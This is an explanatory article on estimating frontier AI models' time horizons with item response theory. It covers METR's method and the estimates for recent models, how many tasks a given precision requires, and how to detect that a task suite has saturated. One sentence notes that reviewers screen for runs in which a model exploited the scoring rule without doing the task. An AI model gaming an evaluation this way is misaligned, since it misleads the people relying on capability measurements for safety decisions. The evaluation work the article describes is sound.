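# Measuring a frontier model's capability when few tasks are hard enough

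## What a capability estimate is and why the top of the scale is the hard part

A capability estimate measures how hard a problem an AI model can solve. An evaluator gives the model a set of test problems, records which ones it solves, and converts the results into a number with a margin of error. These estimates can inform safety decisions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers of frontier models (the most capable systems of their time) have committed to choosing safety measures based on what their models can do. Much of the method comes from psychometrics, the statistics of educational and mental testing, where examiners have long had to place a person on a scale using a limited number of questions.

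Suppose model A solves 97 of 100 problems and model B solves 98 of the same 100. B may be slightly better than A, far better, or somewhat worse. Nearly all the problems were easy for both models, so the comparison depends on the two or three that each one failed, and a single faulty scoring rule or lucky run could reverse the order. If two weaker models had solved 35 and 60 of the same problems, the gap would have been too large to attribute to luck. The strongest models now get results like A's and B's on most of the tests evaluators built to measure them.

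### From solved tasks to a capability level

A task is a test problem with a rule for scoring it, and a task suite is the set of tasks an evaluator uses for one measurement. The number of tasks a model solves depends on how many easy ones the suite contains. Psychometricians avoid this problem by putting tasks and test-takers on the same scale. A model's capability level is its position on that scale, and a task's difficulty is the position at which a test-taker solves it half the time. The model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the two. Item response theory is the family of statistical models built on this idea.

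A model's success curve plots its chance of success against task difficulty. The curve starts near 100% for very easy tasks and falls towards zero for very hard ones, and its slope is how fast it falls. The table measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for a task. It shows two invented models with the same capability level, each with a 50% chance of solving a two-hour task.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, slope 1 | Chance of success, slope 2 |
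|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The evaluator estimates such a curve from a finite list of successes and failures, and a different draw of tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different curve. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the evaluator repeated the measurement many times, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true value. On a scale of human working time, the margin is best thought of as a multiple. For example, an estimate of two hours that may be off by a factor of two has an interval from one hour to four.

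### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known capability estimate for frontier models is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method as item response theory tied to an outside scale. Statisticians ordinarily estimate a task's difficulty from how many test-takers solve it, but METR sets the difficulty beforehand by timing people, which gives the estimate a unit that anyone can understand. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rival measure that the paper also discusses, has no such outside scale, so it can combine many different benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret.

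The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their lengths range from about a second to more than 20 hours. Kwa and colleagues give examples: picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds), fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data by rules the solver has to infer (56 minutes), and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics processors (8 hours).

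METR first has professionals do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the model. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give four hours, compared with an ordinary average of five. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

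The model then attempts each task several times using a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, describes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On the eight-hour research problems in RE-Bench, for instance, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring rule without doing the work.

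METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β is the slope and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% point. Because the formula uses logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, and only the ratio of h to t matters. With a slope of 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds.

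The fitting procedure searches for the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives similar tasks less weight. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task family made up of crosswords of different sizes. A model that can build one of these crosswords can probably build the next, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen crosswords therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

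The same curve yields horizons at other success rates. At 80% the odds are four to one, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter for the models they tested, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a slope of about 0.8, at which the model would still have roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

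However, the 80% figure is read from the same fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move independently. One of the paper's main authors at METR acknowledges that better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve.

### Reading the number

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone. A model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at the horizon depends in large part on which tasks a model can do, rather than on even odds for each task. METR explains that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across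 the whole data set. All runs had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

A time horizon also does not measure the share of jobs a model can do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a working day, partly because the people METR times start each task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. A horizon also applies only to the domain in which it was measured. The METR author reports that the same method gave similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

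People deciding whether to hand work to a model would often prefer a 99% horizon, since some tasks are worth automating only if failures are very rare. METR does not publish one. The same author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each bracket of task length, with scoring errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

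Equal multiples on the scale need not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for the models themselves and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Across the whole suite, human time still predicts difficulty well, which is the main reason to take the scale seriously.

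### The estimates since late 2025

In late 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes such intervals by bootstrapping. A program randomly redraws task families, tasks and runs from the existing data and refits the curve, repeats this thousands of times, and keeps the middle 95% of the estimates. The METR author asks readers to take the interval literally and admits having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

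Adding long tasks helped at first. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The improvement lasted three weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the suite being nearly saturated.

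| Model, on the 228-task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | about 12 |

The first four rows are the January estimates. In March, METR corrected a fitting error, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but this change is small compared with the width of the intervals.

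The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work. Its upper end is an extrapolation, since METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, states that no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. In METR's January data, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes about 16 months. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours between the 20th and 80th percentiles. The interval for Opus 4.6, which was released in February, covers that entire range.

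Despite this uncertainty, Opus 4.6 was clearly very capable. By Cotra's count, it solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The trend over several years is also more certain than any single estimate, because all the models face the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection shifts their horizons in the same direction. But the suite could no longer give a usable estimate of the newest model's horizon.

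When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, it acknowledged the limit in a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure. Adding longer tasks can raise the limit, but changing the tasks also changes the estimates for the same models, so the new estimates cannot be compared directly with the old ones. METR's January revision had raised its horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

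## How to calculate the precision a task suite can give

Before running a model on a task suite, an evaluator can calculate how precise the resulting estimate will be. The calculation uses the human time for each task and guesses at the model's time horizon and slope. It gives the interval width to expect if everything goes well, and shows which additional tasks would narrow the interval. It is based on information, which measures how much a task or suite narrows the estimate at a given capability level.

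### What one task contributes

Take a single task that the model attempts once, with a chance of success p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)). If the model's capability level, ln h, rose by a small amount δ, p would rise by about βp(1−p)δ, because the logistic function σ climbs at a rate of σ(1−σ). The evaluator wants to detect this rise. But a single outcome, scored 1 or 0, also varies by chance, with variance p(1−p). Information is the square of the rise per unit of δ, divided by the variance:

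information from one task = (βp(1−p))² / (p(1−p)) = β² p(1−p)

Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968) defined the information in a test score as the square of a ratio, the rate at which the expected score rises with ability divided by the score's standard deviation. The definition came from calculating confidence intervals, whose width is inversely proportional to the unsquared ratio. Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems* (1980) has a chapter on information functions and scoring weights.

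If the outcomes of different tasks are independent, their information adds up. Write W for the sum of p(1−p) over all tasks in the suite. Then

information from the suite = β²W

standard error of ln h = 1/√(β²W), at best

The words "at best" reflect a mathematical limit. Samejima explains in *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing* that no way of scoring the results can extract more information than this. METR's fitting procedure produces a maximum-likelihood estimate, which comes close to the limit when there are many tasks. Samejima also points out that this standard error is a property of the test at a given level. Reliability, the older measure of a test's quality, depends on who takes the test. Even a badly built test looks reliable if the test-takers differ enough.

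In psychometrics each task usually has its own slope, whereas METR's curve has one slope per model. The information formula is the same in both cases. Birnbaum shows that when tasks differ in slope, the best score weights each task by its slope and ignores its difficulty. Slopes do differ in educational testing. In data from 3,805 examinees on five tests, the correlation between each question and the total score varied at least five times as much as chance would explain. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the same formula to language models and found that many of the questions with low slopes had wrong answer keys.

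If every task has the same known slope, the best score is the number of tasks solved. Two models that each solve 40 of the same 50 tasks then get the same capability estimate, even if one failed the ten easiest and the other the ten hardest. The first model's results, however, do not fit a curve with the assumed slope. If the evaluator instead estimates the slope from the results, the capability estimate also depends on which tasks the model failed.

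The factor p(1−p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The table shows how it shrinks as tasks get easier. The second column gives the length of a task at each value of p, for a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

| Chance of success | Length of task | p(1−p) | Tasks needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 0.25 | 1 |
| 70% | 2 h 55 min | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1 h 11 min | 0.16 | 1.6 |
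| 90% | 18 min | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5 min | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 98% | 1 min | 0.0196 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 20 s | 0.0099 | 25.3 |

A task that the model solves 98% of the time has a p(1−p) about one thirteenth that of a task it solves half the time. The same is true of a task it solves 2% of the time, because the formula is symmetrical. The most informative tasks also change as a model improves. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, the most informative questions shifted from very easy ones at the start to very hard ones at the end.

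### How many tasks a given precision takes

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 give a realistic value for the slope, β. The 50% horizon is about 12 hours, and a percentage in METR's March note implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore about 10.3 times the 80% horizon. Since (h/t)^β = 4 at the 80% horizon, β = ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6.

Suppose the evaluator knows this slope and has independent tasks exactly at the model's level. Each task adds 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09 to the information. For a 95% interval that extends a factor of 2 to either side of the estimate, 1.96 standard errors must equal ln 2, or 0.693. The standard error must then be 0.354, which requires information of 1/0.354², or about 8. The evaluator therefore needs 8/0.09, or about 89, tasks.

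For an interval of a factor k each way, the general formula is

number of tasks = 4 × (1.96 / (β ln k))²

| 95% interval, each way | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 260 | 147 | 94 |
| Factor of 2 | 89 | 50 | 32 |
| Factor of 3 | 36 | 20 | 13 |
| Factor of 4 | 23 | 13 | 8 |

The slope affects precision so strongly because it is squared in the formula. When the curve is flat, a small change in the horizon hardly changes the chance of success on any task, so the evaluator needs many more outcomes to detect it.

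If the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite were all independent and exactly at the model's level, the interval would extend a factor of about 3.2 each way, from 3.7 to 39 hours around a 12-hour estimate. The 14 such tasks in the previous suite would have given a factor of 5.7. These figures are idealised, since the real suite also has shorter tasks that add information and similar tasks that overlap, but they show that the suite is far from a factor of 2. Reaching that would take 89 unrelated tasks at the level of Opus 4.6, and so more task families at that one level than the roughly 80 METR counts across all lengths.

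Some decisions need much less precision. Samejima shows that an examiner who only has to decide whether a candidate is above or below a cut-off needs little information when the candidate is far from it, and that the requirement grows without limit as the gap closes. The same applies to deciding whether a model has passed a capability threshold. Suppose a model has a true horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, and the estimate must be two standard errors above the threshold. The evaluator then needs 11 tasks at the model's level for a threshold of 2 hours, and 93 for a threshold of 8 hours. A suite that gives a very wide interval can therefore still support the conclusion that a model is far above a low threshold.

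### When the evaluator has to estimate the slope as well

With a slope of 0.6, p(1−p) falls slowly as tasks get shorter than the model's horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, it is still at 64% of its maximum on a task of just over an hour. An evaluator could apparently make up for missing 12-hour tasks with somewhat more 1-hour tasks, but only if the slope is known. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the slope from the same results, and an error in the slope becomes an error in the horizon.

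To see how large this error is, convert the chances of success to log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale the success curve is a straight line that falls as tasks get longer. Let x = ln t and give each task the weight w = p(1−p). Three sums over the suite describe where its information lies:

W = Σw

m = Σwx / W

S = Σw(x − m)²

W is the same total as before, m is the weighted mean log length of the tasks, and S measures how widely they spread around that mean. The line can now take the form

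log odds = c − β(x − m)

where c is its height at m. Measuring distances from m makes the errors in c and β uncorrelated, because the weighted distances sum to zero. The variance of the estimate of c is then 1/W, and the variance of the estimate of β is 1/S.

The 50% horizon is the point where the log odds are zero, so ln h = m + c/β. A small error in c moves ln h by that error divided by β. A small error in β moves it by c/β² times the error, in the opposite direction. Squaring these effects, adding the variances and substituting c = β(ln h − m) gives

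Var(ln h) ≈ (1/β²) × [1/W + (ln h − m)²/S]

The first term is the variance if the slope were known. The second is the variance added by extrapolating past the tasks in the suite. It is zero when the informative tasks centre on the model's horizon, and it grows with the square of the distance between their centre and the horizon. A wide spread of task lengths reduces it by making the slope estimate more precise.

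Biologists faced the same problem long before AI evaluators did, in bioassay, where researchers give groups of animals different doses of a substance and record how many respond. Birnbaum notes that the models used for mental tests have counterparts in bioassay. The dose at which half the animals respond corresponds to the 50% horizon, and the variance of its estimate has the same formula. A researcher who has tried only low doses has to extrapolate to find that dose.

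The formula also covers other success rates. For the 80% horizon, the logarithm of that horizon replaces ln h in the second term. The suite that is best for one horizon may therefore be poor for the other.

### A worked example

In this example, a model has a true 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. The suite has 50 independent tasks, ten each at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, so none is longer than the horizon.

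| Task length | Chance of success | p(1−p) | Total for ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 84% | 0.134 | 1.34 |
| 2 h | 78% | 0.173 | 1.73 |
| 4 h | 70% | 0.211 | 2.11 |
| 8 h | 60% | 0.239 | 2.39 |
| 16 h | 50% | 0.250 | 2.50 |

The last column adds up to W = 10.08. The weighted mean log length, m, is 1.591, which corresponds to 4.9 hours, and S is 8.94. Since ln 16 is 2.773, the horizon lies 1.181 above the mean. The variance is therefore

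(1/0.36) × [1/10.08 + 1.181²/8.94] = (1/0.36) × [0.099 + 0.156] = 0.709

The standard error is √0.709 = 0.842. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.65, and e^1.65 is about 5.2, so the 95% interval extends a factor of 5.2 each way, from about 3 to 83 hours. If the slope were known, only the 0.099 would remain in the brackets, and the factor would be 2.8. Most of the variance comes from extrapolation, even though a fifth of the tasks are exactly at the model's level.

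Suppose the evaluator can add 20 tasks. The next table compares three ways of choosing them. The last column applies to the model's 80% horizon, which is about 1.6 hours.

| Suite | 50% horizon, slope known | 50% horizon, slope estimated | 80% horizon, slope estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 50 tasks | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Plus twenty at 1 h | 2.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Plus twenty at 16 h | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
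| Plus ten at 32 h and ten at 64 h | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Adding 20 more 1-hour tasks reduces the factor for the 50% horizon only from 5.2 to 4.9. They increase W, but they also pull the weighted mean further from the horizon. Even an unlimited supply of 1-hour tasks would leave the factor at about 4.7. The evaluator would then know the exact success rate at one hour, but would still depend on the original longer tasks to find out how fast the rate falls with task length. The same 20 tasks are a very good choice for the 80% horizon because that horizon is close to one hour.

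If the slope were known, 16-hour tasks would be the best addition for the 50% horizon, with a factor of 2.3. When the slope is unknown, 32-hour and 64-hour tasks are better, although the model would fail most of them. They extend the suite past the horizon, so the evaluator can interpolate between shorter and longer tasks. A suite that stops at the strongest model's level is therefore too short to measure that model.

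Building 64-hour tasks is hard, so an evaluator may prefer to use a slope estimated from other models. METR found some support for this by refitting its curves many times, each time leaving out one task family and predicting the results on it. A single slope shared by all models predicted better than a separate slope for each. With the shared slope, the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. The extra precision depends on the new model's slope being close to the others'. If it isn't, the estimate will be biased despite its narrow interval.

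### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that the success curve has the right shape, the task lengths are exact, the tasks are independent, and there are enough tasks for the large-sample approximation to hold. Real suites don't fully meet any of these assumptions.

The shape of the curve matters most where the model almost never fails. Adding twenty 1-minute tasks to the original 50 in the worked example reduces the calculated factor from 5.2 to 4.2. Adding twenty 1-hour tasks reduces it less, even though p(1−p) is only 0.016 for each 1-minute task, because very short tasks lie so far from the others that they have great leverage on the slope. The gain is real only if the logistic curve holds from one minute to 16 hours. That curve predicts that the model will fail about one 1-minute task in 60. If the model also fails occasionally for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as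 a careless slip, fitting flattens the whole curve to accommodate those failures.

METR found this effect in its own data when it changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the model's record improved, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours, because the fitted curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks. A wrong curve shape of this kind therefore raises a strong model's estimated 50% horizon and lowers its estimated 80% horizon. It also changes the planning calculation, since the altered data imply a slope of about 0.9, at which a precision of a factor of 2 requires about 40 tasks at the model's level instead of 89.

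Across the other reasonable curves that METR tried, the 50% estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% estimates by a factor of 2. The standard error does not include this variation. The choice of curve is secondary when the interval already spans a factor of 5 each way. But if a suite were large enough to narrow the interval to a factor of 1.5, the two sources of error would be similar in size, and adding tasks of the same lengths would not show which curve is right.

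Errors in the task lengths also make the true uncertainty larger than the calculated uncertainty. METR expects these errors to raise the strongest models' 50% horizons and lower their 80% horizons.

Dependence between tasks makes the calculated interval too narrow. If results within a family of n equally difficult tasks have a correlation of ρ, the family gives as much information as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.3, a family of four counts as about two tasks, and the number of tasks needed for a factor of 2 rises from 89 to about 170. With a correlation of 0.5, a family of ten counts as less than two. Repeated runs of one task are even more correlated, so the calculation uses a single outcome for each task.

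The large-sample approximation has some support from simulations that treated the properties of the test questions, including their slopes, as known. Samejima generated 100 estimates at each of several ability levels and compared their spread with the normal distribution that the theory predicts. The match was fairly good for information values between about 7 and 22, though how much information is enough remains partly a matter of judgement.

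When the slope is unknown, the approximation can fail badly, mainly at the upper end of the horizon's interval. In the worked example, the standard error of the slope is 1/√8.94, or 0.33, so the slope's 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 1.26 and includes zero. A curve with zero slope would never fall to 50%, so these 50 tasks cannot rule out an arbitrarily long horizon. The calculated upper end of 83 hours does not reflect this, because the formula allows only for small errors in the slope.

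Fieller's method, standard in bioassay, avoids the problem. Its interval includes every task length at which the fitted chance of success is statistically compatible with 50%. If the results of the original 50 tasks matched the true curve exactly, the interval would have a lower limit of about 5.7 hours and no upper limit. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided in the same direction. Its lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.3, and its upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate. Adding twenty 16-hour tasks to the original 50 would make the upper limit finite, but still more than 10,000 hours. Adding ten 32-hour tasks and ten 64-hour tasks instead would give an interval of about 6.5 to 85 hours.

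## How to tell that a task suite has reached its ceiling

A suite's ceiling is the capability level above which its scores no longer distinguish stronger models from one another. Headroom is the distance between the strongest model's level and that ceiling. The overall score is a poor guide to either. A suite may have headroom left when the strongest model solves 80% of it, because many of the remaining tasks are too hard for that model, but little left at 70% if the failures are mostly on tasks with faulty scoring. Four checks on the results are better guides.

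### Checking the results

The quickest check is to count the tasks that the model solves between about 10% and 90% of the time. A task solved 10% or 90% of the time provides about a third as much information as one solved 50% of the time, and tasks outside this range add little. The count is rough when there are only a few runs per task. If a model's true success rate on a task is 10%, there is a 53% chance that all six of six runs will fail and the task will look impossible.

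Using the fitted curve instead of the raw rates avoids that problem but creates another when the curve is flat. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the band stretches from 18 minutes to about 470 hours. Almost every task then counts as useful, even if hardly any are longer than the horizon. Counting the tasks above and below the horizon separately is therefore better. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's count implies that the model had mixed results on 10 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours and never solved another five. METR had already acknowledged in January that its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

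The evaluator can then plot the suite's information against capability level and mark the model on the plot. The table lists information by capability level for the 50-task suite from the earlier worked example, which has ten tasks each at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The slope is again 0.6, and the last two columns give the factor by which the 95% interval extends each way.

| Model's true horizon | Information, share of peak | Factor, slope known | Factor, slope estimated |
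|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 100% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 h | 97% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 h | 88% | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 32 h | 74% | 3.1 | 11 |
| 64 h | 60% | 3.5 | 33 |

The information column is misleadingly reassuring. At 64 hours, four times the length of the longest task, the suite still has 60% of its peak information, but the interval is useless unless the evaluator knows the slope from another source. The last column is the one to plot, and it can also be used to express the ceiling as a number. If a decision needs an interval no wider than a factor of 4 each way, this suite's ceiling is between 11 and 12 hours, even though a fifth of its tasks take 16 hours.

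The evaluator should next check where the success curve crosses 50%. If that point lies beyond the longest tasks, the horizon is an extrapolation. The evaluator should also group the tasks by length and confirm that the observed success rate falls below half in some group, since a fitted curve can cross 50% where there are almost no data. A stricter check requires the whole 95% interval for the horizon to lie within the range of task lengths. On METR's 228-task suite, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 pass the stricter check, with upper limits of 8 and about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 passes only the basic check, because its estimate of 12 hours is inside the range but its upper limit of 66 hours is not.

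The last check is to refit the curve without the few hardest tasks. In the 50-task example, removing the ten 16-hour tasks widens the interval for a model with a 16-hour horizon from a factor of 5.2 each way to a factor of about 16. On real data the estimate also changes, and the size of the change shows how much it depends on those few tasks.

METR ran a similar test for another reason, to find out whether models did better on tasks whose statements and solutions were public. It refitted the curves without those 34 tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing RE-Bench, the set of five long research problems, caused almost all of that drop. On four of those problems, Opus 4.5's success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and Opus 4.6's were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

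Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate because the model is unusually good at optimisation problems in general. Even so, the strongest model's estimated horizon was either 7 or 12 hours depending on whether a few tasks of one type were included. Weaker models' estimates changed little when those tasks were removed, because many other tasks constrained their fitted curves.

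### The 14 tasks behind the 2025 time horizons

In December 2025, a critic of METR's time horizons pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. (Another 14 take eight hours or more.) The best models' horizons had risen from about one hour to more than four during that year. The critic argued that solving one or two more tasks in this range would raise a model's horizon significantly, and that nobody should base AI forecasts or investments on so few tasks. A developer could also train for such tasks, because their topics were public.

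The count is correct, but easier and harder tasks also constrain the curve. Fourteen independent tasks exactly at GPT-5's level, with a slope of 0.8, would alone give an interval extending a factor of 3.7 each way, while METR's original interval for GPT-5 extended a factor of 2. By the same formulas, turning one failure into a success raises ln h by about 1/(βW) if the slope is fixed. An interval of a factor of 2 implies a W of about 12.5, so one more solved task would raise GPT-5's horizon by roughly 10%, and two by a little over 20%. That matters when two models are close, but it is small compared with the fourfold rise over the year.

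The critic's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours. Most of these were cybersecurity challenges, and the critic suspected that the developer had deliberately avoided training the model on cybersecurity. But chance alone could explain the failures. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a 25% chance of solving a three-hour task, so it would fail six independent ones about 18% of the time.

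METR's January revision of the suite, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, provides a more direct test. When METR re-estimated the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose by 7%, Claude Opus 4's by 18%, o3's by 29%, GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Their order did not change. The trend remained exponential, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This test is not fully independent, because most of the old tasks stayed in the suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept the tasks and varied the assumptions about human completion times instead. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were less stable.

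The critic was therefore right that single estimates could easily be off by half, but wrong to extend the objection to the trend. In the same post, the critic also showed that a model's overall accuracy, combined with one fixed slope for all models, reproduces the trend, and took this as a sign that the horizon adds little to accuracy. But the theory predicts this result, because when the slope is known, an evaluator needs only the number of tasks solved to estimate capability.

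Thin coverage is also a different problem from a ceiling. The models of early 2025 still failed many longer tasks, which put an upper limit on their horizons. By the end of the year, this was no longer true of the strongest model, Opus 4.5. The upper limit on its horizon came down once METR added longer tasks.

### What a ceiling does to the numbers

If a model solves every task, the maximum-likelihood method gives no finite capability estimate. The likelihood is the product of the predicted chances of success, which all rise with the horizon h, so a longer horizon always fits the results better. Software may still print a number, but it only reflects where the search stopped or an extra assumption built into the fit.

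A single failure may not be enough to estimate a time horizon. If a model fails only the longest task, the best-fitting curve drops vertically somewhere between the two longest tasks. If it fails only a ten-minute task, the fitted success rate rises with task length, so there is no meaningful horizon.

Even before models reach a perfect score, the ceiling compresses the differences between strong ones. On the 50-task suite, models with horizons of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 hours would on average solve 25, 34, 41, 46 and 48 tasks. Each model's horizon is four times the previous one's, but the gain in tasks solved shrinks from nine to two. Chance alone moves the 256-hour model's score by about two tasks in either direction. If developers released these models at regular intervals, progress would appear to level off on a chart of their scores, even though their horizons were growing at a constant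 rate.

Schools faced this problem before AI evaluators did. Tests for a given school year contain few questions that the most able pupils find hard, so those pupils' scores bunch together near full marks. The usual remedy is to give them a test meant for older pupils. In 1972 the psychologist Julian Stanley, at Johns Hopkins University, began giving the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, to seventh- and eighth-graders who had scored near the top of tests for their own age. Their scores on the SAT spread out widely.

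Ceilings also distort measures of how much pupils learn. Suppose two pupils take a test of 40 equally difficult questions at the start and end of a year, and both improve by 0.5 in log odds. A pupil who starts at 50% ends at 62%, a gain of about five questions, while one who starts at 95% ends at 97%, a gain of less than one. Judging teachers by their pupils' score gains would therefore underrate those who teach the strongest classes. Comparing two AI developers by their latest models' gains on an easy benchmark is biased in the same way against the developer that was already ahead.

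### What a perfect score still shows

A perfect score gives no estimate of the horizon, but it does give a lower bound on the success rate. Suppose a model solves all of n independent tasks of the same kind. If its true success rate on such tasks is p, the chance of this result is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance is just 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, it gives a lower bound of 85%, and the exact bound is 86%. The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model solves at least 86% of tasks like these.

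| Tasks, all solved | Exact 95% lower bound | 1 − 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 50 | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 97% | 97% |
| 300 | 99% | 99% |

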